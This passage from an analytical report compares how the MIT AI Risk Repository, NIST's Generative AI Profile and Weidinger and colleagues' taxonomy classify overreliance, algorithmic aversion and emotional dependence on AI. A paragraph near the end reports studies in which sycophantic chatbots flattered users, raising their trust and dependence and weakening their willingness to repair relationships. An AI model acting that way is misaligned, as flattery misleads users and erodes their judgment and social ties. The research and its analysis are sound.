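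The MIT team wanted broad frameworks, so it left out documents about a single category of risk, sector or location. A detailed classification of automation bias in medicine, for example, would be excluded because it covers one category of risk and one sector. Subdomain 5.1 therefore contains passages on overreliance from general surveys of AI risk, often only a paragraph or two long, and leaves out most of the specialist research. It shows which kinds of overreliance people worry about but explains little about how they work.

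### Overreliance in reports of real incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, allows the literature to be compared with actual events. A tool developed by Mylius has used a language model to sort the database's incidents into the MIT categories. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presents the tool as a proof of concept.

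The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covers 988 incidents and gives totals for the five most common domains, which add up to 948. The human-computer interaction and socioeconomic domains share the other 40, so human-computer interaction, which contains subdomains 5.1 and 5.2, accounts for at most 4% of incidents. The page classifies 105 incidents under false or misleading information and 193 under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

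This low share doesn't show that overreliance is rare. Incident reports come mostly from news stories, which tend to focus on what the AI did, and the tool attributes 699 of the 988 cases to AI. If someone follows a chatbot's bad advice, "false information" is the obvious label, even if the person's trust did as much to cause the harm. Emotional dependence may not make the news unless it ends very badly. The share may also be changing. According to TIME, human-computer interaction incidents rose in 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell. The rise includes cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", a popular name for delusions linked to chatbot use.

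The tool's labels need checking. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tool has now processed 1,600 incidents. The initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which researchers compared the tool's labels with the consensus of human experts on 10 incidents. They took one incident from each of the seven domains and an extra one from each of the three most common. Human-computer interaction is not among the three most common in the database's counts, so the pilot probably tested the tool on just one incident from that domain.

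## NIST's Human-AI Configuration compared with subdomain 5.1

Human-AI Configuration is one of the 12 risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile. It covers arrangements of, or interactions between, a person and an AI system that can lead the person to anthropomorphise the system inappropriately or to experience algorithmic aversion, automation bias, over-reliance or emotional entanglement. Most of this overlaps with subdomain 5.1. NIST differs mainly in including distrust and in linking the risk to suggested actions.

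### What "configuration" adds

The word "configuration" draws attention to how an organisation combines people and systems. Suppose two hospitals buy the same system for reading scans. At the first, radiologists record their own finding before they see the system's, while at the second they see the system's finding first. Even if the radiologists are equally good, automation bias is probably a greater risk at the second hospital. The definition of 5.1 starts from users who anthropomorphise, trust or rely on AI, so it gives readers less reason to ask about the order of work.

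A human-AI arrangement can also fail because people trust the system too little. NIST notes that human experts may be unnecessarily "averse" to generative AI and so deprive themselves or others of its benefits. For example, a doctor might dismiss a correct diagnosis that would have helped a patient. Microsoft (2024) adds that under-reliance, like overreliance, can make a person and an AI system perform worse together than either would alone.

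Some evidence suggests that experts are prone to this. In a controlled study, National Intelligence University (2023) found that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. NIST suggests this is because they know too little about how AI works. But its passage on aversion links to research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that points to a different cause. They found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it afterwards, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Training that shows experts a system's mistakes could therefore increase their aversion.

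*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* discusses a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, which distinguishes the misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from its disuse (neglecting it) and its abuse (automating a task without regard for the people involved). Human-AI Configuration covers roughly all three, while subdomain 5.1's definition mostly covers misuse.

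NIST also explains overreliance differently from Weidinger and colleagues, who attributed it to human-like language. In section 2.7 of the profile, NIST says people come to over-rely on generative AI over time because the technology is complex and increasingly reliable. Unlike the 2021 account, this explanation fits a user who stops checking after many correct answers. Section 2.7 does not discuss anthropomorphism, although the definition of Human-AI Configuration lists it. NIST comes closest in the section on false output, where it warns that a language model could claim to be human or to have human traits.

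The NIST profile covers emotional entanglement in one sentence, which mentions "negative psychological impacts" but doesn't describe them. Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* (2024), a commentary on the draft profile, was meant to expand on Human-AI Configuration, but the final version still leaves entanglement largely unexplained.

A footnote weakens the profile's emphasis on arrangements. It offers one way to group the 12 risks and places Human-AI Configuration under "misuse by humans (or malicious use)", along with weapons information and abusive content. A company using this grouping might look for careless or hostile users when the problem was how it had designed the work.

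### Confabulation and bias

NIST uses "confabulation" for false content that a generative system presents confidently. Much of the harm depends on someone believing the content, and automation bias makes that more likely. In the profile's example, a system summarises a patient's records incorrectly, and a doctor then misdiagnoses the patient or recommends the wrong treatment. The system may also invent reasoning or citations to support its answer, which can make the doctor trust the wrong answer more. Confabulation and automation bias can therefore reinforce each other, and an explanation from the system is not always a safeguard.

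Overreliance is linked to bias because generative systems may perform worse for some groups or languages, and people may wrongly trust them to perform equally well for everyone. NIST warns that these groups could end up worse off than if nobody had used the system. Suppose a clinic accepts all the output of a system that is right 95% of the time in English and 80% of the time in another language. Staff rely on it equally in both languages, so an overall reliance rate would not reveal that patients who speak the second language receive wrong output four times as often.

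These connections are useful because the MIT AI Risk Repository files each risk under a single subdomain. It puts false output in 3.1 and unequal performance in 1.3, so a reader of 5.1 has to work out how either relates to overreliance.

### The suggested actions

NIST arranges the profile's 212 suggested actions under the four functions of its general framework and tags each one with the risks it addresses. The tag "Human-AI Configuration" appears on 58 actions (27%) and is the only tag on 17 of them. Neither the MIT taxonomy nor the lists by Weidinger and colleagues have an equivalent set of tagged actions.

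| Function | Tagged actions | All actions | Example of a tagged action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern: set policies and responsibilities | 14 | 58 | Consider users' emotional entanglement before shutting a system down |
| Map: identify uses and risks | 10 | 39 | Track the outcomes of human-AI configurations in order to improve them |
| Measure: test and assess | 23 | 72 | Record human images and mentions of human feelings in interfaces |
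| Manage: respond to risks | 11 | 43 | Have people review output where models are known to perform poorly |

Some of these actions would be easy to carry out. For example, a reviewer could list every human face or claim to have feelings in a chatbot's screens and standard replies. The action on shutdowns is more unusual. Closing a companion service may distress people attached to it, so even a company withdrawing a harmful product needs a plan for its users.

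The tag is less useful for overreliance itself. None of the 58 actions mentions automation bias or users who rely too much on a system's output. One mentions "over reliance", but on quantitative metrics. Many other actions are general good practice, such as having an incident response plan or involving a diverse team, and at least eight mention the origin or provenance of data or content. This is probably because the profile's suggested actions mainly address the topics NIST's working group concentrated on: governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure.

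Filtering by the Human-AI Configuration tag would also miss two relevant actions. The first is to consider psychological impacts when setting risk tiers. It is the only action in which algorithmic aversion is mentioned, and it has six other risk tags but not this one. The second is to record when human operators override the system's decisions. Combined with a check of whether the operator or the system was right, those records would help measure both overreliance and under-reliance. NIST tagged this action only "Information Integrity" because its stated purpose is to find problems with content provenance.

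AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* criticises NIST's general framework for asking for human oversight without examining how AI shapes human decisions. The Generative AI Profile names the relevant biases, which answers part of the criticism. But an organisation could complete all 58 actions and still not know how often its staff accept wrong answers.

### Whether the profile is still current

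NIST had not replaced the Generative AI Profile by June 2026, when its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page still listed the July 2024 edition. NIST also stated there that it was revising the general framework of 2023. In April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile on AI in critical infrastructure. President Trump had revoked the Biden order that prompted the Generative AI Profile in January 2025, but the profile, which is voluntary guidance, stayed available.

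A new edition of the NIST profile might need a different name for the set of risks now grouped under "Human-AI Configuration". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI". According to a notice on NIST's website, the order does not require changes to documents issued earlier, so the category keeps its name for now.

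### NIST's entry in the MIT repository

The MIT team also extracted risks from the profile, one of its 74 source documents. PromptRiskDB lists one record from the profile under 5.1, with an unintentional cause and post-deployment timing. The list doesn't title individual records, but Human-AI Configuration is the only one of NIST's 12 risks that clearly fits 5.1. The same record cannot also appear under 5.2, even though over-reliance can include handing decisions to AI.

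The main problem with filing NIST's Human-AI Configuration under subdomain 5.1 is that algorithmic aversion becomes hard to find. The definition of 5.1 covers only excess trust and attachment, so someone looking for the risk that doctors will ignore good advice has no reason to look there. They might try 7.4, which mentions mistrust of systems that people cannot understand, but a doctor may understand a system well and still reject it after seeing one mistake. IBM's entry on over-reliance and under-reliance is also filed under 5.1, so the subdomain contains at least two records that cover distrust, which its definition doesn't mention.

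The timing label also misses decisions made before deployment. Slattery and colleagues reasonably label timing by when a risk occurs, and harm from a bad configuration usually appears after deployment. But the hospital in the earlier example decided before deployment what its radiologists would see first, and a project team that filters for pre-deployment risks will not find this one. The record also has no link to the 58 actions, so a reader has to go back to the profile to find them.

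MIT's definition of subdomain 5.1 includes weakened social ties and the exploitation of trust, neither of which NIST mentions under Human-AI Configuration. Subdomain 5.2 describes the loss of skills and control, which has no separate category in the NIST profile.

### Four cases under the three schemes

The classifications below are interpretations of the three documents' definitions, and some are debatable. None of the documents classifies these cases itself. The first column of classifications uses the 2022 version of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy.

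| Case | Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | MIT repository | NIST profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor accepts a wrong AI diagnosis | Overreliance if the system's human-like manner misled the doctor; otherwise misinformation harms | 5.1, or 3.1 if the account stresses the false output | Human-AI Configuration (automation bias) and Confabulation |
| A lonely user withdraws from friends for a companion chatbot | Human-computer interaction harms, but no entry fits well | 5.1 | Human-AI Configuration (emotional entanglement) |
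| A user confides secrets that the operator exploits | Obtaining private information | 5.1, or 2.1 if the account stresses privacy | Data Privacy; also Human-AI Configuration if attachment led to the disclosure |
| A manager hands hiring decisions to a system and loses the skill | No entry fits well; the 2023 revision covers loss of skills | 5.2 | Human-AI Configuration (over-reliance); also Harmful Bias if the choices discriminate |

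The NIST profile covers only generative AI. It excludes a conventional program that labels scans as healthy or diseased, although a doctor can defer to that program just as easily as to a generative one.

The classification of the exploited secrets case varies most. Weidinger and colleagues' introduction to their area mentions both unsafe use by people who overestimate a model and new ways to violate users' privacy. PromptRiskDB shows that the MIT team filed this passage under 5.1 and identified neither people nor AI as the clear cause. NIST would treat the case mainly as a privacy risk, but its definition of that risk refers to "unauthorized" use. If the user had accepted terms that let the operator use the conversations, the case might not qualify, even though the operator was taking advantage of the user's trust.

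The doctor and the lonely user share a category in both the MIT and NIST schemes, although they seem to have little in common. A fifth case, in which a doctor rejects a correct diagnosis, would have a clear place only in the NIST profile.

### Should misplaced trust and emotional dependence share a category?

The argument for grouping the two risks is that both may begin when a person responds to a system as if it were human. Gabriel and colleagues give an example of a user in crisis that involves both risks, which PromptRiskDB reproduces. They extend the concern to people who ask for medical, legal or financial advice. Attachment in such cases makes a wrong answer more dangerous, and a company that assessed the risks separately might miss how one worsens the other.

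*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) gives this argument some support. The study followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, each randomly assigned to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. Those who used it more each day also reported more loneliness and dependence and less contact with other people. However, participants chose how much to use it, so the study can't show whether heavy use caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

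Among heavy users, those assigned non-personal conversations showed greater dependence than those assigned open-ended ones. A company therefore cannot assume that only companion products carry the emotional risk.

Two other experiments suggest that flattery, as well as human-likeness, can both increase trust in a chatbot and weaken social ties. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments, which had 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. People who received flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers measured intentions shortly after the conversation, so the lasting effect on relationships is unknown.

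The evidence that anthropomorphism is the common cause is weaker. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' trust game, making a chatbot more human-like did not increase trust, and pilots have over-relied on warning lights they had no attachment to. In *The Decision to Verify*, however, warmth made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers. A warm or flattering manner seems a more likely cause than human-likeness in general, but it explains only some overreliance.

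Overreliance and dependence also require different measures. A researcher with the correct answers can score overreliance in a single session, but Fang and colleagues needed questionnaires and a four-week trial to study dependence. A single score for the whole category would have to combine an error rate with a loneliness scale, so a change in that score would be hard to interpret.

The people harmed are often different too. Patients suffer when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis, and rejected applicants bear much of the harm when a manager defers to a poor hiring system. Emotional dependence mainly harms the user and people close to them. It may also be concentrated in a small group. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. It found that a small number of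 users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. An average across all users could hide serious harm to that group.

Remedies for trusting wrong answers may do nothing for emotional dependence, and vice versa. Clickable sources help people reject wrong answers, but they give a lonely user no reason to call a friend. Limits on daily use might reduce dependence, but they would not stop a lawyer from copying an invented citation, which takes only a few minutes. Greater accuracy reduces the number of wrong answers without making a companion chatbot easier to leave. Withdrawing a faulty diagnostic aid protects patients, but withdrawing a companion chatbot can cause distress, as NIST recognises in its action on shutdowns.

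A shared category therefore makes the most sense for products that offer both advice and companionship, since attachment may affect whether people check what they are told. Even for these products, developers need to test separately for wrong answers and for dependence. For a diagnostic aid that doctors use for a few minutes per patient, distrust is a more likely problem than emotional dependence, and only NIST's definition, of the three, would give a hospital reason to look for it.
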